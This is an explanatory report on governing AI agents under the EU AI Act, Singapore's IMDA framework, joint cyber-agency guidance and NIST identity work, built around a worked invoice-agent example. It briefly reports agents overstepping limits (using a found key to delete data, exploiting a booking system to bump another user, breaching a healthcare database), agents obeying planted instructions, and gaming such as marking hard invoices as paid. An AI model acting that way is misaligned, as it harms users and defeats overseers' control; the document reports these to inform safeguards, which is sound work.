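| The firm recruits with an agent sold for "any office task", without consistent exclusions | The vendor |
| The firm uses its invoice agent to sort job applications | The firm |
| The firm lets the recruitment agent search social media, which the vendor's assessment did not cover | The firm, if the change is a substantial modification |
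| The vendor adds the same tool itself | The vendor, which may have to assess the system again |

A firm could accidentally become a provider if a personnel officer made a single request for its invoice agent to screen 200 job applications. The firm would then need technical documentation, a conformity assessment and a registration in the EU's database, despite knowing little about how the agent works. The simplest protection is to deny the invoice agent access to the personnel department's files.

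*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives some help to a firm that becomes a provider by turning another company's system into a high-risk one. The original provider must now supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. However, this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. Most original providers will presumably include such a statement, so firms that become providers by accident are least likely to get help. If an original provider owes this cooperation and refuses, authorities can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller companies.

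The recruitment vendor must also have written agreements with the companies that supply its model and tools, covering the information and technical access it needs. It can feasibly make these agreements with a language model provider or a paid search service, but hardly with every website the agent might read, so the agent needs a fixed list of sources, as it does under data protection law.

A new tool is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Connecting a different calendar probably does neither. Letting the agent search social media could affect compliance, because photographs and personal posts introduce new risks of discrimination. A provider can avoid many disputes by listing the permitted tools in its assessment and testing the agent with each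 one.

The hardest case is an agent that finds a new tool itself, as the PocketOS agent did when it found a key in an unrelated file. Article 25 assigns responsibility to a company that changes a system, but here neither the vendor nor the customer decided to change anything. Probably the best answer is that the provider should have foreseen and prevented this under Article 9, which would leave responsibility with the provider. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which would be more useful if they covered this case.

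### What the employer must do (Article 26)

As deployer, the employer must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the agent, and if it finds a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities. It must also tell candidates that it is using a high-risk system on them. This is easy for ten people but harder for the other 390, who never applied and many of whom may not have heard of the firm.

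Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, which must describe the human oversight measures. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic when they argue that the Act obliges providers to specify oversight measures but does not oblige deployers to carry them out. If the instructions require a recruiter to review 20 rejected candidates before any message goes out, an employer that skips the review is not following them. The criticism is stronger when the instructions are vague. An instruction to "ensure appropriate human oversight" would leave almost nothing for the employer to implement or the authorities to enforce, so an employer should read the oversight instructions before signing the contract.

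Article 26 fits an agent least well on input data. The deployer must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, but only to the extent that it controls them. With an ordinary scoring tool, the employer uploads the applications and so controls them. The recruitment agent finds its own candidates at steps 4 to 10. The provider's data quality duties in Article 10 cover the data used to train and test the system, not the profiles it finds later. An employer that selects the job boards therefore takes on a duty that it might avoid by leaving the choice to the agent. The vendor can prevent this avoidance if its instructions require customers to choose the sources and check which candidates those sources leave out.

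The Act also requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems, but not to ordinary private employers. If an agent rejected a job applicant, that would still raise questions under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

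### Dates and standards

The European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to apply. The main dates are now as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most prohibitions, and the duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
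| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, with four more months for existing systems to mark generated content |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for systems in regulated products |

A recruitment agent already on the market before December 2027 will be exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, it must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption suits a machine whose design stays the same for years, but agents change often, and a new language model could well count as a significant change, so most vendors probably can't rely on the exemption for long. It still gives them a reason to launch before December 2027 and postpone major improvements.

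One of the main reasons for the delay was that the harmonised standards were late. European bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published their references in its Official Journal, a provider that follows them is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. In May 2026, according to Data Protection Report, drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management were open for public comment, while most others were still being prepared. Gardhouse and colleagues, writing later, expected the standards by the fourth quarter of 2026.

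Even finished standards may resolve few compliance questions about agents. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the standard on accuracy will describe metrics and methods without setting the minimum accuracy a system needs to be sold. Providers of most Annex III systems, including recruitment systems, assess their own compliance. Outside assessment bodies mainly check regulated products and some biometric systems. The Digital Omnibus added the words "Agentic AI" to the Act, but only in a list of codes that these bodies use when they apply for official recognition, so the recruitment vendor will probably never need the code.

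The classification guidelines are also late. The Commission extended its consultation on them until 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), an article by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

### Whether the Act covers agents

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are "sufficient to cover AI agents", although it calls these views preliminary. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) supports this reading, arguing that legislators chose a technology-neutral definition so that they would not have to update it whenever AI changed. The Act's definition of an AI system includes varying levels of autonomy and outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, so it is hard to think of an agent built on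 a language model that would fall outside it.

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, reached a similar conclusion in *Ahead of the Curve*, a June 2025 report by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk about the report, Staes-Polet describes an agent as a general-purpose model with added "scaffolding", the software that lets it plan and use tools. The Act therefore regulates an agent under both its rules for models and its rules for systems. The report maps possible safeguards to particular articles of the Act. It gives model providers special responsibility because they have the most expertise and resources, but recognises that system providers and deployers have duties too.

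Rules for models can apply to agents that are not high-risk. The Commission may consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether it poses "systemic risk", and the provider of such a model must assess and reduce that risk. A voluntary code of practice describes how. Its 24 signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta. Under the code, every signatory with such a model must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These risks are serious, but they have little to do with everyday failures such as wrongly rejecting an accounts clerk or sending a payment to a false bank account, so for those failures the model rules are a poor substitute for duties on the agent itself.

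Critics accept that the Act applies to agents but argue that its duties fit them badly. They have a good case on oversight of individual steps, because Article 14 lets the provider decide where a person must intervene. Listing mandatory checkpoints in the Act would probably have been worse, since a checkpoint that suits a recruitment system would make no sense for border control. The details belong in standards and guidelines, and the Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 25 and 26 and on the technical requirements.

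ACM, a professional association for computer scientists, wants oversight to become continuous. Its European policy committee calls the Act a strong foundation but finds gaps in the wider EU rules on agents (*Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe*, 2025). Article 9 already requires providers to manage risk continuously, and Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the systems they use. Authorities have a much less continuous view because they depend largely on registrations, incident reports and their own investigations. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a company may struggle to show that an agent caused an incident when several components contributed to it.

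Osmond and Jego argue that a fixed "intended purpose" cannot describe an agent, and that the division between provider and deployer breaks down when a customer connects a model to its own tools and database. Article 25 addresses much of this, because a customer that builds a recruitment agent this way becomes a provider itself. It is less effective if the resulting agent isn't high-risk. For example, a customer can authorize an invoice agent to send ten times as much money without changing its purpose or risk class, and Article 25 will have no effect.

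The most serious gap concerns agents that belong to different companies. The Commission treats linked agents as one system, but this works only when somebody has configured them for a common purpose, not when they just happen to interact. The Commission places tools that help candidates tailor their CVs outside the recruitment category because the candidate controls them. Suppose 300 of the 400 candidates use such tools, and the tools learn which phrases the recruitment agent ranks higher. The candidates' CVs become more alike, and the ranking starts to measure who has the best tool. No company is responsible for this combined result, since every system is working as its provider intended.

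The code of practice covers part of this problem. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, notes that it lists collusion and coordination failures among the tendencies that model providers should evaluate, and techniques for safe "ecosystems" of agents among the safeguards. Nugteren treats those safeguards as required, but Gardhouse and colleagues read the code as letting each provider decide whether to adopt them. Gardhouse and Oueslati, in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, add that the code does not explain what to do when harm arises only from the interaction between agents, or whether model providers are responsible for that harm. The recruitment vendor can at least test its agent on CVs written by other agents, since it can easily foresee that candidates will submit such CVs.

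## Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Singapore's government wrote a framework specifically for agents, whereas most of the bodies discussed so far have had to fit agents into rules they wrote for other systems. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, developed it from Singapore's general AI framework of 2020. The launch statement from Teo's ministry (MDDI), *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The intended audience therefore includes the firm that rents the invoice agent.

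*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of academic work, describes Singapore's framework as apparently the only formal one that explicitly addresses agentic AI. That was reasonable in January, but Berkeley researchers published an agent profile of the NIST framework in February, and the OCC's November framework for bank examiners also covers agents.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four dimensions: assess and bound the risks, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and enable users to act responsibly. Version 1.5 was released on 20 May, after more than 60 companies commented on the original. It added material on risks that arise when several agents interact, advice on managing changes, ways to detect careless approvals, and case studies. The framework remains voluntary and carries no penalties, and IMDA mostly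 phrases its advice as what organisations "should consider".

### Limiting what the agent can do

IMDA distinguishes an agent's *action-space* from its *autonomy*. Action-space is what the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how freely it decides what to do, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An invoice agent that follows a fixed procedure has little autonomy, but its action-space is still dangerous if it can send money.

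The possible harm depends on factors such as how sensitive the agent's data are, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. Greater autonomy, complicated tasks and contact with outside systems make a failure more likely. So does using another company's agent, because the customer can see and control less of it.

An organisation should first ask whether it needs an agent, since ordinary software with fixed rules may do the job better. If it goes ahead, IMDA recommends giving the agent only the tools and data its task requires, making it follow a written procedure for routine work, and preparing a way to take it offline. Limits should preferably work the same way every time, so blocking a tool is better than prompting the agent not to use it. The purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, in which some models often ignored a written rule,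 supports this preference.

As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, but that is only an upper limit. For example, an accounts employee may have permission to read the whole mailbox, change supplier records and release payments, but few agents need all three.

Dayos, a company that automates office work, used similar factors to set permissions for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The last factor is easy to overlook, but a checkpoint gives no protection if nobody has time to use it. The agent resolves 60% of requests, such as password resets, with no engineer involved. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. It doesn't handle the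 remaining 10%, which include changes to security and permissions. The OCC's risk tiers use similar factors.

### Keeping people accountable

AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) quotes Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, telling Parliament that agents "can act for us, but they cannot answer for us". IMDA accordingly suggests that organisations divide responsibility among the leaders who decide the permitted uses, the teams that build and test the agent, security staff, and users. A contract with an outside vendor should specify the vendor's obligations in areas such as security, performance and data protection. If the vendor can't offer basic features such as narrowly scoped keys and logs of tool calls, the customer should consider another product or give the agent a smaller job. Even a small firm with no power to negotiate can limit what the agent does.

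Like the Spanish AEPD, IMDA recommends checkpoints for high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions. It adds a fourth category, actions that cross a limit the user has set, such as purchases above a certain amount. This recognises that two users of the same agent may accept different risks.

Singapore's framework gives more detailed advice than most on what happens after an organisation has set up checkpoints for human approval. The main concern is automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well so far. Under the framework, approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. Reviewers may need to be able to edit a plan as well as accept or reject it, and organisations can require a written reason for high-risk decisions. Organisations should also track how often reviewers reject or change the agent's proposals and how long they take, since few rejections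 or very quick answers may indicate rubber-stamping. If no supervisor can be reached, the system should refuse the action.

### Testing, release and changes

IMDA recommends testing the whole workflow as well as the final output. Testers should check whether the agent completes the task, follows procedure, asks for approval when it should, calls the right tools in the right order, and handles errors. IMDA also recommends repeating the tests, and testing agents together as well as separately.

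Checking only the outcome can miss serious misbehaviour. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent in Australia whose task was to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user got a place might have counted this as a success.

Google and several Singapore agencies tested agents that operate a computer much as a person does. One agent helped people apply for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases it included personal details that the application didn't need. In the reasoning that the testers logged at each step, the agent sometimes described the details as relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to use everything it had received. IMDA warns that such reasoning may not faithfully explain an agent's actions, but it helped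 the testers identify specific problems to try to fix.

In October, IMDA followed up with a starter kit for testing agents, developed in consultation with more than 20 companies that deploy or test them. According to Chee, the kit covers what information an agent accessed, what decisions it made along the way, and whether it stayed within its permissions. IMDA also announced the first five companies accredited to test AI systems for others.

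Testing can't anticipate everything, so IMDA recommends releasing an agent gradually, for example to experienced users first, with a few approved tools, or on low-risk systems. A gradual release is better at limiting early losses than at showing that an agent is safe. The firm might start its agent on 50 invoices a week from long-standing suppliers. If the agent processed 400 invoices over eight weeks without a wrong payment, its error rate could still be as high as about 0.75% (at 95% confidence, assuming errors are independent), or 1.5 wrong payments a week at full volume.

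Later changes need review in proportion to their risk. IMDA suggests that minor changes, such as refining a prompt, may need only a light review, while a new model may need a full one. A light review of prompt changes is not enough for an agent that handles money, since a small edit can have a large effect.

### Preparing users

IMDA distinguishes people who deal with an organisation's agent from people who use an agent in their own work. If a firm uses an agent to process invoices, a supplier's employee who emails an invoice is in the first group. The firm should tell them when they make contact that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do, and whom to contact if something goes wrong. The firm's accounts employee is in the second group and also needs training in how agents fail and how to supervise them.

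Employees may also forget how to do the work themselves. If the invoice agent stopped for a week, somebody would have to match 200 invoices with orders and pay them by hand. The firm could have staff process a few invoices this way each month to keep in practice.

### Tencent's coding assistant

Tencent's CodeBuddy can plan, write, test and deploy code. Its default permissions, as IMDA presents them, vary with the risk of each action.

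| Action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Read files | No approval needed |
| Edit files | Approval lasts for one session |
| Run system commands | Approval is permanent for that project or command |
| Make network requests | Approval needed |
| Use outside tools | Rules to allow, ask or deny, plus a trust check for each new tool server |

Users can loosen these settings for a prototype with no access to live systems, or tighten them for a project that holds secrets. CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language before the user approves them. PocketOS's data loss began with a deletion request to its hosting company. Under these defaults, a developer would probably have had to approve it, unless an earlier approval already covered it.

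Permanent approvals reduce the number of prompts, but they also cover circumstances the developer hasn't seen. Tencent tries to catch such cases through monitoring. In its example, a developer has permanently approved a command that downloads documentation, and the agent later adds a second command that writes an unexpected file. CodeBuddy can then ask for approval again. Tencent doesn't report how many suspicious commands the monitoring misses. If the agent also writes the explanations of its commands, a user who can't read a command has to trust the agent's description of it.

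### The government's phased rollout

GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, introduced two coding agents, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use the agents, and only on low-risk systems. The agents also couldn't connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections.

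GovTech used this phase to prepare controls for the next one. It began setting up central logging, tried out a way to limit agents to approved tool servers, and had testers attack these safeguards. The second phase, which was just beginning in May, makes the agents available to developers in other agencies and then to contractors. GovTech is adding outside tools gradually, starting with the design program Figma.

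GovTech also now lets users run agents in sandboxes, closed environments where an agent can carry out some commands without asking for approval each time. This addresses reviewer fatigue better than telling reviewers to pay attention, because a mistake inside a well-built sandbox can do little damage.

The sequence is sensible because GovTech started on the controls for outside tools before it let agents use those tools. The published account omits the number of mistakes in the first phase and the results that would have postponed the second, so another organisation that copies the order of the phases has to set its own criteria for moving between them.

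### The invoice workflow redesigned

The case study closest to the invoice agent is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against these limits and keeps salaries and account numbers hidden from the agent. The firm with 200 invoices a week can enforce similar limits through its payment system, without special hardware.

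Suppose in a typical week six suppliers change their bank details, ten invoices exceed either $10,000 or the amount of the order, and ten letters need individual wording. The following design applies the framework's advice, though the framework doesn't prescribe one.

| Step | What the agent may still do | What a person does | Approvals a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4. Reads and compares | Read the invoice mailbox, orders and supplier records | Nothing | 0 |
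| 5. Looks for confirmation | Search the official company register, but not the open web | Nothing | 0 |
| 6. Updates the supplier record | Report a change, but not make it | Phones the supplier on the number already on file, then enters the new account | 6 |
| 7. Schedules the payment | Queue payments to accounts on file, within the order amount and $10,000 | Decides the exceptions and releases the queue once a day | 15 |
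| 8. Writes to the supplier | Draft letters, but not send them | Checks and sends them | 10 |
| 9. Logs the case | Add entries, but not change or delete them | Nothing | 0 |

Ordinary accounting software can send the standard acknowledgements, which leaves 31 approvals a week instead of the 600 under the AEPD's checkpoints. Those 31 take three hours, at ten minutes for each phone call and daily release, five for each exceptional payment and two for each letter. The 600 would take five hours at half a minute each.

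IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, which on a strict reading could mean a separate decision on each of the 200. It also describes a form of human involvement in which people approve only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount. The daily release is a compromise in which somebody sees the list before any money leaves. It is the weakest checkpoint, because an employee won't study 40 payments closely in ten minutes. This matters less because the payment system has already rejected any payment to an unknown account.

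The greatest improvement is at step 6. A criminal with a convincing web page could deceive the original agent, but now has to deceive an employee who is phoning the real supplier. The firm must protect the phone number as carefully as the account number. Otherwise the criminal could send one email to change the phone number and a second to change the account number. The agent could still queue a duplicate invoice or one for goods that never arrived. Software can look for duplicates, but somebody has to confirm the delivery.

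Tracking rejections, one of the suggested tests for rubber-stamping, would work poorly at step 6. There are six changes a week, or about 26 a month, so if one in 100 is fraudulent, even a perfect reviewer would have nothing to reject in about 77% of months. Response times are more useful, since nobody can phone a supplier and approve the change within 20 seconds. Planting fake requests would also work.

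### GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability framework

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) offers a more systematic way to choose controls. Its Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework, developed mainly at GovTech, starts from what an agent can do by itself, such as run code, search the internet or make payments. The framework focuses on capabilities rather than a list of tools because different tools often do the same thing, a single tool can serve many purposes, and new tools appear constantly.

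An organisation applies the framework in five steps:

1. It identifies which of 13 capabilities the agent has, and describes its components (such as the model and memory) and its design (such as access controls).
2. It looks up the associated risks in a register. Each risk has a source, a way of failing and a resulting harm. The agent may make a mistake, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool may malfunction.
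3. It scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and sets aside those below its chosen thresholds.
4. It applies the controls linked to the remaining risks. Some are mandatory, some it can adapt, and others are recommended for high-risk systems.
5. It judges whether the risk that remains is acceptable.

Khoo and colleagues assess the risks of two hypothetical agents. A research agent that searches the web has 38 risks, of which ten meet the thresholds and lead to 17 controls. An agent that builds web applications has 48 risks, of which 25 meet the thresholds. The second agent has more capabilities, but its owner also set a lower likelihood threshold, so the two totals aren't directly comparable. One of those 25 risks is the deletion of database tables or files, which scores 4 for likelihood partly because of the Replit incident.

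The original invoice agent has several of the riskier capabilities, including business transactions, internet access, data management and "official communication", or sending messages on an organisation's behalf without human oversight. The redesign removes official communication and narrows the other three. A manager could use ARC in the same way before buying an agent, to see how many controls each capability would require and whether the capability justifies them.

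A firm should set the thresholds carefully because a risk must meet both to stay on the list. In the research example, the minimum is 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. A firm using the same thresholds would drop the risk of a $2 million payment to a fraudster if that risk scored 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood. A firm should keep every risk with the highest impact score, however unlikely it seems. Khoo and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the register's risks and controls are the right ones.

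### What agentic risk management still lacks

In May 2026 Singapore also hosted an international meeting on AI safety, where researchers, companies and officials compared ways to manage the risks of AI agents. They found growing agreement on principles such as giving agents minimal permissions. Practices borrowed from ordinary computer security were the most mature. Governing multiple agents that create or interact with one another remained a pressing problem, as did managing tools and stored memories from outside suppliers.

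The participants also identified these gaps:

- ways to assess agents that change themselves through experience
- methods for discovering risks that nobody has listed yet
- ways to price agents' failures for insurance and decide who is responsible for them
- research on how people supervise agents after release
- procedures for retiring an agent safely

Retirement is the easiest of these to overlook. When the firm replaces its invoice agent, it must cancel the old logins, end any tasks still running, delete personal data it no longer needs, and keep the logs investigators might later need. IMDA mentions removing agent identities an organisation no longer needs, but gives no full procedure for retirement.

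The participants also acknowledged that the controls they compared address agents that malfunction or are attacked or misused, but not agents that work exactly as engineered while effectively pursuing the wrong goals.

### Objections to a voluntary framework

The framework's obvious weakness is that it is voluntary, and careless companies are probably the least likely to follow it. In October, after an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian healthcare database, members of Singapore's parliament asked how well the country was protected. The government answered that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents and that it is reviewing how to strengthen them (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). It was also considering stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI (CNA, 2026, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI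 uses*). Stricter expectations may come first in finance, where the Monetary Authority of Singapore plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful.

The framework's voluntary status makes it faster to update. IMDA revised its text within four months, while the EU has postponed its high-risk duties for AI agents used in recruitment until December 2027. Because so much of the text is optional, a customer that puts the framework into a contract should specify which measures apply, such as a ban on the agent changing supplier records.

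A more serious objection is that most of the case studies describe what organisations did without measuring whether it reduced harm. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, and Cyber Sierra says its agent cut a questionnaire task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes, but neither gives an error rate. In another case study, Stability Solutions designed its 26 internal agents to have access to as much information as possible, whereas IMDA's framework recommends the minimum. GovTech could provide better evidence by publishing the mistakes and near misses from each phase of its rollout.

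The missing evidence matters much more for training, audits of reviewers, and prompts that ask an agent to reflect on its plan than for access controls, because those measures depend on how people or models behave. If an access control works, an agent without permission to change a bank account can't change it, and no trial is needed to show this.

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands showed that approvals have the same problem. IMDA recognises that approvals can become routine and that continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale. However, as with the NIST framework, an organisation can adopt the easy measures, such as approval prompts, and leave out the limits on permissions. In the invoice case, an employee could then have 600 approvals a week to handle while the agent could still change any supplier's account.

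## Government guidance on agent security, identity and incidents

Cyber security agencies see an agent as software that both holds credentials and reads material from strangers. Ordinary software may do one of these, as when payroll software logs in to a bank or a spam filter reads strangers' emails. Because an agent does both, someone who can get it to read their text may be able to use its credentials. Security bodies therefore concentrate on what an agent's login permits, who else could use it, and how quickly the organisation can withdraw it.

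### The joint guidance of April 2026

The most comprehensive advice of this kind is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The directorate's cyber security centre wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2026) announced its release on 30 April.

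The agencies' main advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access. This is stricter than anything in the NIST or Singapore frameworks. The agencies also advise organisations to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since removing an unnecessary process is safer than automating it.

The agencies sort the risks into five categories. The last column illustrates each with the invoice agent.

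| Risk | What can go wrong | At the invoice firm |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or somebody misuses its identity | A criminal who controls one minor tool gets the agent to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure, for example because the system checks permissions only once | The firm withdraws a permission at noon, but the agent keeps using it until the evening |
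| Behaviour | The agent takes shortcuts, misreads its task or obeys a planted instruction | Told to empty the queue, the agent marks difficult invoices as paid |
| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | A research agent invents a confirmation, and the payment agent relies on it |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Three logs record the new account number, but none shows why the agent accepted it |

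To illustrate privilege risk, the agencies describe a procurement agent with wide access to a company's financial systems, email and contracts. The company reviewed these permissions only when it launched the agent. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool the agent uses, and uses it to modify contracts and approve payments. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which somebody without authority tricks a program that has it. The logs look normal because the agent carried out each action under its own name.

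The agencies make more than 100 recommendations and arrange them by stage. These are among the most useful for the invoice agent:

- **Design:** give each agent its own identity, keep a register of agents, and refuse access to any that aren't on it.
- **Development:** restrict the agent to approved tools, and prevent it from changing its own permissions.
- **Deployment:** expand its access gradually, keep it from writing to the logs, and have it stop and ask when it is uncertain.
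- **Operation:** let people, never the agent, decide which actions need approval, and check its permissions at every request.

A small firm could not carry out 100 recommendations, and the agencies say little about which to do first. The restriction to low-risk tasks partly makes up for this, because a firm that follows it needs far fewer of the other controls. On a strict reading, the restriction would rule out letting the agent change bank details or send payments. The redesigned workflow in the section on Singapore's framework comes close to complying, since the agent only reads, compares, drafts and queues payments to known accounts. But the agencies acknowledge that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so evidently many organisations already use them for more than low-risk work.

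The agencies suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and add a person for high stakes. This recommendation needs caution because agents can share blind spots, as Gekker and colleagues warned. If one checking agent misses 10% of bad payments, two that make unrelated mistakes would together miss 1%, but two copies of the same model might still miss nearly 10%. A firm therefore shouldn't count a second copy of the same check as independent.

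The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) followed up on 24 July with a shorter notice on oversight. Its suggestions include live monitoring, alerts for unauthorised behaviour, logs of actions and outcomes, and a way to interrupt or halt the agent.

### Neither a person nor a fixed program

Most access controls are designed for known people or fixed programs. An employer knows each person's job and can ask why they opened a file. A fixed program usually has a *service account*, a login for software, and its engineers can list in advance every operation it will perform.

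An agent acts for somebody but chooses the operations itself. It may pass part of the job to other agents, along with the authority to do it. Its behaviour can change when the vendor updates the model or when it reads a different email. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online logins, described the resulting mismatch in comments to NIST, writing that people and agents expect fine-grained decisions from access systems that are still maturing.

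Firms in a hurry often give an agent an existing login instead of its own. If the agent uses an employee's login to change a supplier's account number, the records will show that the employee made the change. If it uses a shared service account, the records may not show which program made the change or for whom.

Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, gives a hypothetical example of the risk of shared accounts. To meet a tight deadline, a team connects a procurement agent through an existing account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceeded the agent's authority. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details during a supposed data fix, and the finance system approved the changes automatically. Bradshaw recommends that each agent have a named human sponsor, a limited mandate, narrow permissions, a declared level of autonomy and records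 reliable enough to use in an investigation.

A separate identity for the agent would make the invoice firm's records clearer, since they could show that the agent changed an account on behalf of a particular employee. The change could still be wrong, and the firm would still have to decide what the agent may do with that identity.

### NIST's work on agent identity

In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, set out a possible project for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. The centre builds example systems from commercially available products and publishes instructions for copying them. The concept paper consists largely of questions, and several of them have no easy answer:

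- How can an organisation limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do?
- How does an agent prove that it has authority for a specific action, and how does it act on somebody's behalf?
- How should an organisation issue, update and revoke an agent's keys?
- What if an agent combines data that its user may see separately but not together?

The last question could easily arise with invoices. An employee may have permission to read any single invoice from a law firm, but the total spent on lawyers would reveal a confidential merger. If an agent adds up the invoices for that employee, it discloses the merger without opening a restricted file.

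Booth and colleagues propose starting from existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a person give an app limited access to an account without handing over the password, and SPIFFE, which gives running software a cryptographic identity. This is sensible because many organisations already own products that support such standards, and waiting for new ones would leave agents on shared logins for longer.

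The proposed project covers only agents inside an organisation and leaves those from untrusted outsiders for later. It also excludes systems that only retrieve documents to answer questions, so it would not deal with an assistant like the one in the EchoLeak case. The first exclusion will matter more to the invoice firm as suppliers start using agents to send invoices and answer queries. The firm can issue an identity to its own agent, but it needs some other way to verify a supplier's.

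The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In NIST's 27 August post *Back to the Future*, Fisher and Galluzzo drew on those responses to describe five bad habits: sharing personal logins with agents, giving them long-lived keys, granting them broad access, running them under a local user's account, and relying too heavily on human approval.

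Fisher and Galluzzo explain that an ordinary key does not prove who is using it, because anyone with a copy can use it. They also warn that an agent may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access, much as PocketOS's agent did. They compare approval fatigue to what happens when criminals send login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim accepts one.

Booth and three co-authors published a second post on 27 October, on design principles for identity systems. NIST aims to eventually publish a practice guide with a working example, which would be more useful to most firms than principles.

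Several readers who commented on the August post thought that identity was only part of the problem. They argued that an organisation can know every agent and grant every permission properly, and still lose track of whether an agent is doing what somebody authorised. One pointed out that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. This is correct, and it is a good reason to keep access as limited as possible.

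### Permissions for a single invoice

The joint guidance recommends permissions that cover only the resources and operations the job needs, expire when the job is complete, and end immediately if the organisation revokes them. The table shows one way to apply this to the two most dangerous steps of the invoice workflow.

| | Step 6: supplier record | Step 7: payment |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | An employee has phoned the supplier and entered the account number the supplier gave | The invoice matches an unpaid order, and no change of bank details is pending |
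| What the agent may do | Write that number into that supplier's record | Queue one payment of the invoiced amount to the account on file |
| Expiry | After one use or ten minutes | After one use or ten minutes |
| Grounds for revocation | The employee has doubts about the call | Somebody disputes the invoice |

Ordinary software with fixed rules should check the conditions and issue the permissions. If a language model did this instead, a persuasive email might also lead it to issue the wrong permissions. The accounting and payment systems must then enforce the limits, because a written instruction to the agent would not enforce them.

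At step 6, the agent begins with no authority to change anything. After the phone call, it can enter only the number the employee confirmed, so a false web page can't alter the result. In a firm with one accounting system, it would be simpler for the employee to save the number. Letting the agent do it is more useful if the number has to go into several systems.

The permission at step 7 specifies the recipient and the amount, so a thief who stole it could only pay a genuine supplier what the firm already owed. A thief who stole a standing login that allows payments of up to $10,000 each to anyone could queue 40 payments in a morning and take $400,000.

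A key's scope matters more than its lifespan. The agent could still have carried out the PocketOS deletion with a key that expired after ten minutes, if it had found the key in time, but not with a permanent key limited to web domains. Short-lived permissions mainly protect against theft and forgotten old keys.

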